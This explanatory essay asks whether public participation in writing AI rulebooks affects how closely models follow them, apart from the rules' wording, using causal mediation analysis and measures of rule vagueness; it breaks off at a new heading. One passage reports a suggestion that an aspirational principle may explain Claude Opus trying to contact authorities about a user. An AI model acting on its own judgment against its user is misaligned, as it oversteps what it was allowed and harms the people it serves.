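# Can the effect of public participation in writing AI rules be separated from what the rules say?

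## Background: how AI rules are written, and the argument about process and content

A *rulebook* is the set of written rules or principles that a developer trains or tells an AI system to follow. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write rulebooks for their models. Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Rulebooks vary widely in length. Anthropic trained an early research model with 16 short principles at each of two stages (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022, *Constitutional AI*). It released a successor to those principles, a new constitution for Claude, on 21 January 2026 (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). The new constitution is 84 pages long, according to *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*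 (Mor, Abend and colleagues).

There are two broad ways to write a rulebook. In *expert drafting*, the developer's staff, lawyers or other specialists write the rules. In a *participatory process*, members of the public propose, discuss or vote on them, through online crowdsourcing or in a citizens' assembly, a panel of ordinary people who deliberate before making recommendations.

Experts drafted the current rulebooks of both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone on the staff can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group from across the company approves the result. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback on its constitution, but wrote it in-house. In the best-known participatory case, a 2023 experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and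 colleagues trained a model on principles that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on.

Some cases fall between public and expert rule-writing. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked candidate answers to difficult prompts and explained their choices, but did not review the Model Spec itself. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the participants' disagreements with the Spec into proposed amendments, and OpenAI decided internally which ones to adopt. Anyone comparing "public" rules with "expert" rules has to decide how to classify such cases, and that choice could change the result.

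The usual case for involving the public is about fairness. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a fair procedure. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes human input that serves as evidence from human input that carries authority, and suggests that Collective Constitutional AI probably mixes the two. Neither idea implies that having the public write the rules improves *adherence*, which is how reliably an AI system's behaviour complies with its rules.

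Adherence is how closely a system's behavior matches what a text requires, so editing the text can change the score even if the system stays the same. When OpenAI reported that its models' adherence to the Model Spec had improved, it added that policy updates might explain some of the difference. The same problem arises when comparing two sets of AI rules by how well each model follows its own rulebook.

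### How rule text enters training

Bai and colleagues introduced a training method called Constitutional AI and published its steps in enough detail to trace a written rule through to the model's behaviour.

The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. In their worked example, a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. Each principle paired an instruction to criticise the answer, for instance by identifying anything harmful or illegal in it, with an instruction to rewrite it in light of the criticism. The rewritten answer described the hacking as an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, picking one of the 16 principles at random for each round. They then fine-tuned a model (that is, trained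 it further) on the revised answers and ordinary helpful ones.

In the next stage the fine-tuned model produced two answers, A and B, to each prompt. A separate "feedback model" received the conversation, both answers and one randomly drawn principle, such as an instruction to prefer what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. The researchers recorded the probabilities p_A and p_B that the feedback model gave to each option, and normalised them into a label:

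label for A = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

If the feedback model gave A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the label for A would be 0.75. These labels, mixed with human judgments of helpfulness, trained a preference model, which scores answers. The score became the reward in reinforcement learning, which shifts the model being trained towards answers that score well.

The rule text therefore affects training at two points, the critique and the pairwise judgment. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, compare both to what a court does, because both require deciding what a rule means in a particular case. They point out that a model applying a rule to minimise harm might count only physical injury, or emotional and reputational damage as well, and might switch between these readings unpredictably. A vague principle could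 therefore produce labels near one half, which teach the model little, or confident labels based on a reading nobody chose.

The feedback model considers one principle at a time, so it never applies two conflicting principles in the same judgment. Conflicting principles therefore lead to inconsistent labels across the dataset, and the preference model learns some blend of the two.

Engineering choices can also hide differences between texts. When Bai and colleagues let the feedback model reason step by step before choosing, its labels came out close to 0 or 1, and the trained model learned to give more extreme responses. They fixed this by limiting every label to between 0.4 and 0.6. With that limit, a precise rule that yields a label of 0.99 and a vague one that yields 0.65 both end up with a label of 0.6. If a researcher found that vagueness had no effect in such a system, the limit might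 be the only reason.

This procedure uses the text of the principles but no information about who wrote them or how people agreed on them. If a citizens' assembly and a legal department wrote the same 16 principles, the training would be the same with either set.

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) treats models as close analogues of judges, because law and AI alignment both try to shape future decisions through written language and its interpretation. But when a statute is ambiguous, judges can often consult the record of how it came about. He et al. note that Constitutional AI has no comparable record.

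Public participation can also affect a model through routes other than the content of the rules, and a study designer should know them. A developer could name the rules' authors in a preamble. A model could learn about a citizens' assembly from news coverage in its general training data. OpenAI published the responses it collected from the public as a dataset, and a developer who trained on that dataset would bring the participants' views into the model without using a rulebook. Staff might also test a system more carefully after promising the public that it would follow the rules.

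Since 2022, Anthropic has replaced its list of standalone principles with a document that explains its reasons, and Claude uses that document to generate training conversations, model answers and rankings of answers. The text remains the main input. The path from text to model is less direct at OpenAI, which writes the Model Spec primarily for human readers and leaves out the details of training. People decide how to teach the model each part of the Spec. The claim that a model learns from the text and not from the process of writing it therefore applies most clearly to Constitutional AI, and a researcher would need to check it again for any other method.

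### The argument in four steps

An obvious way to test whether public participation improves adherence to rules is a *matched-content swap*, in which researchers vary the real or stated authorship of the rules, keep their text the same or equivalent, and see whether behaviour changes. The argument against relying on this design is as follows.

1. Participatory processes reliably leave *fingerprints* in rule text. A fingerprint is a feature that one way of writing rules produces systematically more often than another. The alleged fingerprints of participation are vagueness, aspiration and contradiction.
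2. Those features change adherence.
3. So the process acts on adherence through the text, and a matched-content swap switches that route off.
4. So the swap answers a different question from the policymaker's, or a question with no definite meaning.

None of the works named above contains the whole argument. Its first two steps come from work on participatory AI, and the rest come from causal inference, the study of how to tell what an intervention changes. The steps need different kinds of evidence, and a reader can accept some without accepting the others.

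Step 1 is a claim about a pattern, so a single pair of rulebooks cannot establish it. A researcher would need many rulebooks from each kind of process, all written to the same brief, and coders who did not know which process had produced each one. The researcher would also have to separate the public's habits from the organisers', because organisers often reword public statements before using them to train a model.

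The closest published version of this step comes from He and colleagues, who argue that many publicly sourced principles would work poorly as standalone statutes because they are too vague. But they did not compare public and expert drafting, and they tested rules that a developer had chosen. They adapted 56 rules from Claude's earlier constitution and asked five language models whether real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Expert drafting therefore produces ambiguity too, but this test does not establish whether public drafting produces more.

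Vague wording helps a group agree because each member can read a preferred meaning into the text, as He and colleagues observe of legislatures. Public participation could plausibly make rules vaguer for this reason, but so could drafting within a company whose research, policy and legal staff all have to agree. OpenAI reports the opposite, that consensus was often possible once people wrote the trade-offs down precisely, though its account deserves some discount because it describes the company's own work.

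Two further facts count against a simple version of step 1. Some changes from OpenAI's public exercise clarified wording that had left room for interpretation, so public input can make a text less vague. Experts also sometimes choose aspirational rules deliberately. OpenAI describes its approach as "realistically aspirational" and usually aims up to three months ahead of what its models currently do, while Anthropic now prefers broad principles with explanations to specific rules in most areas. A difference that researchers found by comparing public rules with a developer's 2023 list might therefore disappear, or reverse, if they used the 2026 documents instead.

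**Step 2** calls for an experiment that changes one feature of a text, such as its vagueness, and measures the effect on adherence. The measurement must stay equally strict as the rule becomes vaguer, or a vague rule will look easy to follow. The early evidence is limited. Bai and colleagues found that rewording principles to discourage overreaction seemed to improve behaviour, but they judged this by inspection. They also found that the number of principles made no significant difference to how harmless the revised answers were. Harmlessness is a different outcome from adherence, since a model can be harmless and still ignore half of its rules.

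**Step 3** is partly a matter of logic. If the two texts are identical, we don't need an experiment to show that no difference between them can affect the result. If they are only "equivalent", someone has to show that they match on the features in dispute. Two rules can cover the same topic while one is much vaguer than the other, so a swap that matched them by topic would leave the fingerprint in place.

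The step holds even if the text is not the only route by which the process has an effect. If it is the only route, as in a strict run of Constitutional AI, the swap will show no difference beyond chance, even if the choice of process matters a great deal in practice. When there are other routes, such as a stated author or extra care by staff, the swap will measure the effects of whichever ones the researcher has left open. Interpreting the result therefore requires a list of the routes and some evidence about each.

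**Step 4** contains two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that the swap measures a different effect from the one a policymaker needs to know. A policymaker who chooses between convening an assembly and leaving the work to staff also gets whatever text results, so they need to know the total effect of that choice, not the direct effect that remains when the text is fixed. This follows fairly easily if steps 1 and 2 hold even roughly. The swap may still be the right design for finding out whether a model treats a rule differently when told that the public wrote it.

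The ambitious claim is that the swap's question has no definite meaning. Defending it requires showing either that the texts in question could not realistically have come from both processes, or that "the same content" cannot be defined once the process changes. This looks too strong as a general claim. Either process could produce a rule against an AI system lying, and an experimenter can attach any author's name to any text and record what happens. The claim is more promising for real authorship and for texts that only one of the processes would produce, but it has to be argued case by case.

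## Choosing which effect to estimate

Studies of whether public participation improves adherence can estimate any of several effects, so two careful ones can reach opposite answers and both be right. Medical researchers have long faced the same difficulty, because a treatment often works partly by changing something else that also affects the patient.

In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), Pearl gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease or change how well the drug works. Someone deciding whether the drug benefits patients, given how much aspirin they actually take, needs to know its total effect, including any effect through aspirin. Someone deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment needs to know the drug's effect both with a set dose of aspirin and with none. A manufacturer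 hoping to eliminate the headaches needs to know whether the drug would still work if patients took only the aspirin they would have taken without the drug.

The process of writing AI rules corresponds to the drug, and the text of the rules corresponds to the aspirin. Any other way the process affects adherence, such as when the model is told who wrote the rules, corresponds to what the drug does without the aspirin.

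### The effects in words and in notation

Suppose a developer needs rules on a list of topics, such as medical advice and political persuasion. Let A = 1 if a participatory process produces the rules and A = 0 if experts draft them. Let M be the resulting text and Y the trained model's adherence. Statisticians call M a *mediator* because it lies on the causal path from A to Y.

Y(1) is the adherence a model would show on a topic if a public process had produced the rule, and Y(0) is the adherence it would show if experts had. M(1) and M(0) are the texts that each process would produce. Y(a, m) is the adherence if the process were a and someone set the text to m. These are *potential outcomes*, which describe what would happen under some condition, whether or not that condition ever occurs. E[ ] means the average over all topics.

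The *total effect* is the whole difference in adherence from using one process instead of the other, with the text free to differ:

TE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Researchers can estimate the total effect of public participation, including any effect through what the rules say, by randomly assigning topics to the two writing processes, training models on the resulting text, and comparing how well the models follow the rules. They don't need to measure any feature of the text.

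The *controlled direct effect* is the difference that remains between the processes when someone sets the text to the same fixed wording, m:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

A matched-content swap with identical wording estimates the controlled direct effect. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) point out in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* that there is a separate controlled direct effect for every possible value m of the mediator, which here is the rulebook. A swap that uses one rulebook therefore estimates the effect for that rulebook only, and the effect could differ for another.

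Setting the text also differs from adjusting for it statistically afterwards. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that adjusting for the mediator (here, the text), then the most common way to estimate a direct effect, can bias the estimate. Suppose experts write vaguely only about topics that are hard for any model, while the public also writes vaguely about easy ones. An analyst who compared only the vague rules would be comparing public rules on easy and hard topics with expert rules on hard topics alone, which would make the public process look better than it is.

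Two teams could both report a "direct" effect of participation and mean different things, because the meaning depends on what each team includes in M. If M is the complete wording, the direct effect excludes every effect of the text, but if M is only a score for vagueness, the direct effect still includes the effects of any contradictions that the public process introduces.

*Natural* effects divide the total effect into a part that goes through the text and a part that does not. Robins and Greenland defined them under the names "pure" and "total" direct and indirect effects, and Pearl later renamed the pure direct effect "natural", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). The *natural direct effect* is the result of switching to the public process while each topic keeps the text that experts would have written for it. The *natural indirect effect* is the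 result of then letting the text change as well:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

NIE = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

The two add up to the total effect. But a researcher could equally change the text first and the rest of the process second, which gives another pair:

NIE′ = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

NDE′ = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(1))]

This pair also adds up to the total effect, but its direct and indirect parts generally differ from those of the other pair. In *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019) argue that asking for a single direct share and a single indirect share assumes that the two routes do not affect each other. They call that assumption arbitrary and do not regard the difference between the pairs as a defect.

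A more serious difficulty is that nobody can normally observe Y(1, M(0)) for a patient. A doctor would have to leave the patient untreated to see how much aspirin they took, then treat the same patient from the same starting point with that amount of aspirin. Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014) object in *Mediation misgivings* that the definition joins two logically incompatible states of the world. Robins and colleagues allow an exception for the rare studies in which one subject can validly go through both conditions.

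Rule-writing is closer to that exception than most of medicine is. Experts and a public panel can each write a rule on the same topic, and a developer can train identical copies of a model on either text. A researcher could take the experts' text, tell one copy that the public wrote it, and observe Y(1, M(0)) directly. This works for stated authorship, but it is much less clear what the experiment would be for real authorship, since the public did not write that text.

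A further complication is that M(0) is not a fixed fact about a topic. The same lawyers might write a different rule a month later, and a second citizens' assembly would not reproduce the wording of the one before it. The *interventional* version of these effects suits this situation better. The researcher draws the text at random from the range that a process tends to produce. If G(1) is a draw from the public's range and G(0) a draw from the experts', then:

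Interventional direct effect = E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]

Interventional indirect effect = E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

Nguyen and colleagues credit these definitions to several groups, including VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins in 2014. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) contains an earlier form, which treats the natural direct effect as a special case of an effect with a randomly drawn mediator. The paper adds that the natural effect has empirical meaning only if researchers explain how the intervention could be carried out in practice.

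Interventional effects also require weaker assumptions. Suppose a public process takes longer, and staff use the extra months to polish the wording and test the model. The extra time results from the process and affects both the text and adherence. The guide *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* notes that data can still identify interventional effects in such cases, but not natural ones. However, the interventional effects need not add up to the total effect, because a text drawn at random may suit a topic less well than the text someone wrote for it.

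### An invented example

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that models follow precise rules 90% of the time and vague rules 70% of the time, with judges applying the same standard to both. Of the rules a public process produces, 60% are vague, compared with 20% of those experts produce. For any given wording, who wrote the rule doesn't affect how often models follow it.

Adherence with the public process = 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 70 = 78%

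Adherence with expert drafting = 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86%

The total effect of choosing the public process is −8 points of adherence. The controlled direct effect is 0, whether the researcher fixes a precise text or a vague one. A team that ran only a matched-content swap would correctly report that authorship makes no difference. If a government concluded from this that the choice of process makes no difference either, and chose the public one, adherence would be 8 points lower.

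Now suppose that public authorship also raises adherence by 3 points whatever the wording. Adherence with the public process rises to 81%, so the total effect is −5 points while the controlled direct effect is +3. A study of the total effect would find that public participation reduces adherence, while a study of the controlled direct effect would find that it increases adherence. Larger samples would only make each team more confident in its own answer, because the teams are estimating different effects.

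In a third version, the benefit of public authorship depends on the wording. It is 3 points for precise rules and 10 for vague ones, perhaps because a model gives a vague rule more weight when it believes that many people stand behind it. Adherence then looks like this:

| | Precise rules | Vague rules |
|---|---|---|
| Expert authorship | 90% | 70% |
| Public authorship | 93% | 80% |

Adherence is 0.4 × 93 + 0.6 × 80 = 85.2% with the public process and 86% with the expert process. The total effect is −0.8 points, which many studies would be too small to distinguish from zero. It is this small because the public's vaguer text lowers adherence by several points and public authorship raises it by almost as much.

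The direct effect now depends on the text. If v is the share of vague rules in a settled rulebook, public authorship adds 3 + 7v points. The effect is 3 points for a wholly precise rulebook, 10 for a wholly vague one, 4.4 for the mixture experts usually write and 7.2 for the mixture the public usually writes.

The natural effects vary in the same way. Pearl showed that, under certain assumptions, the natural direct effect is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how often the reference process produces each kind of text. If vague rules fall on topics at random, the two ways of dividing the total effect are:

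−0.8 = 4.4 (direct, with the experts' texts) − 5.2 (indirect)

−0.8 = 7.2 (direct, with the public's texts) − 8 (indirect)

People who speak of a *pure process effect* mean the part of a process's effect that is independent of what the rules say. This effect is 0 in the first version of the example and 3 in the second, because within each version public authorship has the same effect at every wording. In the third version the effect varies with the wording, so no such number exists. Robins and Greenland's term "pure direct effect" could mislead a reader here, since it refers to the 4.4, which depends on how often experts write vague rules. If 40% of the experts' rules became vague, the figure would rise to 5.8 without any change in how a model responds to public authorship.

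This partly supports the claim that the swap's question has no definite meaning. When the benefit of authorship varies with the wording, participation has no single direct effect. But the controlled direct effect at any given text is still definite, and a researcher can report it by stating which text was used.

Subtracting the direct effect from the total gives the indirect effect when the process and the text don't interact. In the second version, −5 − 3 gives −8, the effect of the difference in texts. In the third version, the process and the text interact, and the answer is −3.8 with a precise text and −10.8 with a vague one. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, the remainder then no longer has a meaningful causal interpretation. Robins and Greenland showed that researchers can still estimate how much of a harm they could prevent by controlling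 the mediator. If a developer required precise wording from both processes, the public process would go from 0.8 points behind to 3 points ahead, a change of 3.8. That is useful to someone considering such a requirement, but it doesn't measure how much of the original effect went through the text.

So far, vague rules have been spread across topics at random. Suppose instead that two topics in every ten are politically contested and that experts write vague rules on exactly those two, while the public's vague rules are still spread at random. Public authorship still adds 3 points to any precise rule. It adds 20 points to a vague rule on a contested topic and 7.5 points to a vague rule on any other topic, so the average for vague rules across all topics is still 10. The natural direct effect, which keeps the experts' text for each topic, is now (2 × 20 + 8 × 3) / 10 = 6.4 points. The interventional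 direct effect, which draws texts regardless of topic, is still 4.4 points.

An experiment that randomised both authorship and vagueness would not reveal this. Researchers would find average benefits of 3 and 10 points, as before, and if they weighted them by the experts' mixture, they would report 4.4 as the natural effect. Robins and colleagues constructed a medical case with the same structure, a pair of hypothetical studies of a drug for river blindness. A patient's willingness to accept care affected both whether they took the drug outside a trial and how much they gained from a clinic open only to trial participants. No experiment on the treatment and the drug alone could have detected the problem. For AI rules, researchers could detect it by recording each text's topic and analysing the contested topics separately. If they also drew the texts separately for the two kinds of topic,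 the interventional effect would be 6.4 as well.

### Matching the effect to the decision

Three decisions about public participation each require a different comparison. G* is the text a drafting office would produce from the public's material.

| Decision | Comparison | Value in the third version |
|---|---|---|
| Fund a public process in place of expert drafting | E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] | −0.8 |
| Credit the public for a settled text | E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)] | +3 to +10, depending on the text |
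| Add a drafting office to a public process | E[Y(1, G*)] − E[Y(1)] | +5.2, if the office matches the experts' 20% vague rules |

A funder needs the total effect, which is the combined effect of the text, the facilitators, the voting method and any editing by the organisers. Two public processes that edit differently could have total effects of opposite sign, so a funder should look for evidence on the kind of process they intend to pay for. Adherence is also only one consideration, and someone who values a fair procedure might reasonably accept a 5-point loss in adherence.

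A developer decides whether to credit the public after the text exists, so the relevant figure is the controlled direct effect at that text. Because an honest developer will credit the public only for rules the public wrote, the relevant figure in the third version is usually the 7.2 points for the public's mixture. A swap that used a developer's own precise rules would suggest 3 points and understate the benefit by more than half.

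The effect also depends on whom the developer tells about the rules' authorship. A line in the rulebook that names the authors may reach the model during training, while a press release may not. A swap that changed only that line would miss any extra care staff took because of the publicity.

The drafting office suits the interventional approach because it would change the overall mix of texts rather than impose one fixed wording. In the second version, with its constant 3-point benefit, an office that cut the share of the public's rules that are vague from 60% to 20% would raise adherence from 81% to 89%. In the third version, adherence would rise from 85.2% to 90.4%, a smaller gain because public authorship had already made up for some of the vagueness.

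Real offices may not match the experts' mixture. If an office left 30% of the rules vague, adherence in the third version would be 89.1%, a gain of 3.9 points. Nguyen and colleagues recommend defining the effect around an intervention that someone might make, even if it is not one of the standard interventional effects. A study of a drafting office would therefore need to find out what such an office does to texts before choosing the distribution to draw from.

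The interventional direct effect also has a practical meaning here. In the third version, it is the 90.4 − 86 = 4.4 points by which a public process would beat expert drafting if it had an office that matched the experts' mixture. This assumes that the benefit of public authorship survives the editing, which it might not if the office rewrote so much that crediting the public was no longer accurate.

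Naimi and colleagues argue that nobody can base policy on natural effects. They discuss women on hormone therapy, who see doctors more often and so have more mammograms, which find more of their cancers. A health service can offer mammograms to a defined group of women, but it can't give each untreated woman the screening she would have had on hormone therapy. A rulebook's developer has an easier task, because it can ask the experts what they would have written on each topic. But if the developer then used the experts' text, the process would be public in name only. Few developers would want that as a policy, even if it made a good experiment.

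### The case for direct effects

Direct effects still matter because knowing why a process works can change what a developer should do. If participation improves adherence only because the public writes clearer rules on some topics, staff could get the same improvement without public participation by writing equally clear rules. If part of the improvement comes from authorship, copying the style would not reproduce all of it. The total effect alone cannot distinguish these cases. In the third version of the example, a developer who saw only the −0.8 might drop public participation, when the better response would be to keep it and hire a drafting office.

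Naimi and colleagues are sceptical of appeals to mechanism and see limited use in an analysis with ambiguous implications for action, but their criticism is of natural effects. They suggest that public health researchers estimate controlled direct effects instead, because these describe what would happen if someone changed the exposure and also set the mediator. A matched-content swap with a stated text meets that standard.

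A related defence divides a treatment into its parts. Robins and colleagues consider a cigarette without nicotine. They assume, among other things, that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure and that the other toxins do not affect blood pressure. Under these assumptions, trial data on quitting smoking can predict the heart attack rate among people who switch to the new cigarette. Researchers can test the prediction once the cigarette is on sale. The experiment removes a real component, so nobody has to imagine one smoker in two incompatible states.

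A participatory process has components, such as who supplies the wording and whose name goes on the document. A researcher can test the effect of the name directly by changing it and leaving the wording alone. Other components are harder to separate. If staff take more care because they made promises to an assembly, a researcher can't easily reproduce that care without an assembly. The case for separating the effects is therefore strong for labels, such as the name, but weaker for the process as a whole.

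Direct effects may also apply more widely than total effects. Pearl cites a birth-control pill that doctors suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also raises the risk of clots, so the pill indirectly reduced that risk by preventing pregnancy. Its total effect therefore depended on how likely its users were to become pregnant, which varies with marital status and other circumstances, while its direct effect was a stable biological relationship. Similarly, the total effect of a citizens' assembly depends on its brief and its editors, but a model's response to an author's name might not. That response must be similar across texts for the direct effect to generalise. In the third version of the example it ranges from 3 to 10 points, so researchers who want to generalise should estimate it at several texts, including some that each process typically produces.

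Some questions are about direct effects. Pearl notes that courts in American employment discrimination cases ask whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race or sex and everything else had been the same. An auditor might similarly want to know whether a model follows a rule less reliably when the rule is attributed to members of the public, or to people from a particular country. The auditor would need to keep the text fixed, because otherwise the model could be responding to a difference in the rules themselves.

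The total effect also stops being relevant once a board has adopted a rulebook or a regulator has required one, because the text is then fixed and the choice between writing processes is no longer open. The developer can still decide whether to name the authors in the rulebook, and the effect to estimate for that decision is the controlled direct effect at the adopted text.

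## Measuring vagueness, aspiration and contradiction in a set of rules

Vagueness, aspiration and contradiction are separate features of a set of rules, though people who suspect that public participation has a detectable effect on the wording often mention them together, as if they were one fault. A rulebook can have any one of them without the others, and a test that detects one can miss the other two.

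A *vague* rule leaves cases undecided. One rule that He and colleagues adapted from Claude's earlier constitution forbids "specific medical advice" but allows general medical discussion. Suppose a user asks how much ibuprofen an adult can take in a day, and the model repeats the dose printed on the packet. Two careful readers could disagree about whether that is specific advice. To measure a rule's vagueness, a researcher gives several coders cases that clearly fall within the rule's subject and asks them whether the rule allows each response, forbids it or leaves the matter open. The rule is vaguer the more often coders who agree on the facts give different answers or agree that the matter is open.

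An *aspirational* rule names a goal without an act. Another of the adapted rules requires a response to "minimize long-term risks for humanity", which gives a model no guidance when someone wants help with a spreadsheet. A coder labels a rule aspirational if they cannot name, from the text alone, anything that a response must include or leave out. The medical rule is not aspirational, because a response must leave out a personal prescription, even though the rule's boundary is unclear. To apply the rule about humanity, each coder would first have to decide what endangers humanity. A model would too, and it might then choose surprising means. Nadeem, He and colleagues suggest in *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI* that a principle about being "less risky for humanity in the long run" could explain why Claude Opus might try to contact the authorities about a user. In their full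 paper, they add that a causal link is difficult to draw.

*Contradictory* rules require different choices in the same case. To test a pair of rules, coders try to write a realistic request that no single response could answer while following both, then check whether the rulebook ranks one above the other. In the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, one member of the public proposed that AI should not have human emotions and another that it should have emotion. A chatbot asked about its feelings cannot follow both. He and colleagues also list as contradictory a proposal that AI should always be "intensely honest" and one that it should always take people's feelings into account. Under this test, that pair would usually not count as contradictory, because a truthful answer can also be tactful. Individuals submitted these proposals, so neither pair shows that a finished public rulebook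 contradicts itself. In developers' lists too, a principle in favour of being as helpful as possible often conflicts with rules about safety.

### Interpretive entropy

He and colleagues measure vagueness by how much reasonable interpreters disagree. They count an interpretation as reasonable if it relies on the rule's text, has some legal or practical justification and is logically coherent. Take one rule and one scenario, which consists of a user's request and a model's response. Each interpreter judges whether the response complies, and P(y) is the share of interpreters who give the judgment y, either yes or no. The *interpretive entropy* of the rule in that scenario is:

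D = −[P(yes) log₂ P(yes) + P(no) log₂ P(no)]

The result is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 bit when the interpreters divide evenly. (A judgment that nobody gives contributes 0.) A rule's overall score is its average across many scenarios. With five judges, only three values are possible:

| Split | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | −(1 × log₂ 1) | 0 bits |
| 4–1 | −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) | 0.72 bits |
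| 3–2 | −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) | 0.97 bits |

One dissenter raises the score most of the way to its maximum, and a second adds only 0.25 bits. An average of 0.36 could therefore come from a lone dissenter in half of the scenarios or a 3–2 split in 37% of them, so a study should report the splits as well as the average.

The interpreters in He and colleagues' study were five openly available language models: two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama. The scenarios came from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers kept the English conversations of intermediate length, about 166,000, and drew 5,000 at random for testing. They ran all 56 rules on 1,000 of these and only the five rules with the highest entropy on the full 5,000.

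Among the 20 rules that left at least one judge dissenting in more than half of the scenarios, the two that divided the panel most often were a rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination (94% of scenarios) and a rule that it must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" (86%). Their average entropies were 0.81 and 0.75 bits. Together with the percentages, these imply that the panel split 3–2 in roughly half of all scenarios for each rule, so one eccentric judge can't explain all the disagreement.

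All 56 rules came from a developer's own constitution, so expert drafting does not guarantee precision. The size of the result needs more caution, because unanimity among five judges is a demanding standard. If each judge independently departed from the usual answer in 13% of scenarios, the panel would fail to be unanimous in about half of them (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5). With ten such judges, the share would be about 75%. Researchers can compare rulebooks on this figure only if the panels are the same size.

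The adaptation may also have made the rules harder to apply. Anthropic's originals were for choosing which of two responses better fitted a principle, but He and colleagues turned them into absolute requirements. It is often easier to judge which of two answers is friendlier than whether one answer is friendly enough. The 20-of-56 result comes from the adapted rules, and the originals may have caused less disagreement in training.

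Entropy can also be a poor measure of a rule's vagueness when the rule is irrelevant to the response. If the response is computer code, one judge may decide that it complies with the equality rule because it does nothing against equality, while another decides that it fails because it never mentions equality. They disagree about when the rule applies, not about what equality requires. A prohibition on a narrow topic can have the opposite problem. Most conversations have nothing to do with medicine, so almost any response complies with the medical rule, and the rule's average entropy will be low even if judges disagree about every medical case. A study of fingerprints should therefore test each rule on cases where it applies.

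*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative measure that handles relevance better. Each rater answers two questions about a case: does the rule permit it, and does the rule prohibit it? In the paper's example, a school forbids students to use AI for homework, and a student uses AI to quiz herself. A rater might answer no to both questions, which the researchers record as 0.5, halfway between a firm yes (1) and a firm no (0). If x is the average across raters, the disagreement score for a case is 4x(1 − x). Five raters who all gave firm answers would produce a score of 0, 0.64 or 0.96, depending on how they split, which is close to the entropy values. If all five thought the rule left the case open, the score would be 1, the maximum, whereas raters forced to choose yes or no could all give the same answer and make the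 rule look clear when it isn't.

### Judges who share a reading

Agreement among judges is evidence of a clear rule only if the same judges would have disagreed about an unclear one. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, warn that models from the same family share biases, so their agreement does not show that a text is unambiguous. The five-model panel that He and colleagues used contained two pairs of related models, so it may be closer to three independent judges than to five.

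In their data, the choice of interpreters strongly affected which rules scored highest. In a second test, they gave a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, 12 instructions for reading a rule, adapted from the principles that American judges use to interpret statutes. One instruction was to follow the ordinary meaning of the words strictly, and another was to serve the rule's purpose even where that meant departing from the words. The rule about long-term risks for humanity had the highest entropy of all 56 in this test, at 0.36 bits. That rule and the four with the next-highest scores were all outside the top 19 with the five-model panel.

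The equality rule moved in the other direction. It ranked first with the panel but was the most stable of all the rules when one model read it under different instructions. Even the most divisive combination of instructions produced an entropy of only 0.03 bits.

Shared habits probably explain part of this. Without instructions, all five models tended to read rules broadly. For a rule about minimising existential risks, which resembles the one about long-term risks, the broad reading dominated completely. The models could therefore agree with each other even though the text allowed a stricter reading with a different answer. If the public wrote many rules of this kind and experts wrote many like the equality rule, the experts' rules would score as vaguer with a panel of models, but the public's would score as vaguer with a single model given varied instructions. A researcher should choose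 the interpreters before seeing the scores, and preferably use both methods. Dong and colleagues cite work by Clifford and colleagues, who found that different models applying the same constitution agreed only 73% of the time and concluded that principles can only be evaluated together with their interpreters.

Human judges bring other problems, and can disagree with each other more than models do. Berlin and Swanda, who work at the technology company Cisco, wrote detailed definitions of three kinds of harmful content, one of them more than 300 lines long. People and three leading models from different companies then used the definitions to label 392 conversations from a safety benchmark. On whether a conversation showed an intent to commit nonviolent crime, three people failed to agree in 30.1% of cases and the three models in 8.4%. For harassment, the figures were much closer, at 4.3% and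 3.8%.

The human figure overstates how vague the definition of nonviolent crime was, because some of the disagreement came from the difficulty of using a long document. When Berlin and Swanda examined the cases where most people and most models differed, they found that annotators sometimes filed a conversation under a neighbouring category instead of applying the definition in front of them. The same problem could affect a comparison of rulebooks, since one process may produce a one-page list and the other an 84-page explanation. Human coders would need enough training to use both, and a study should report their disagreement separately from the models'.

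### Wording that only sounds vague

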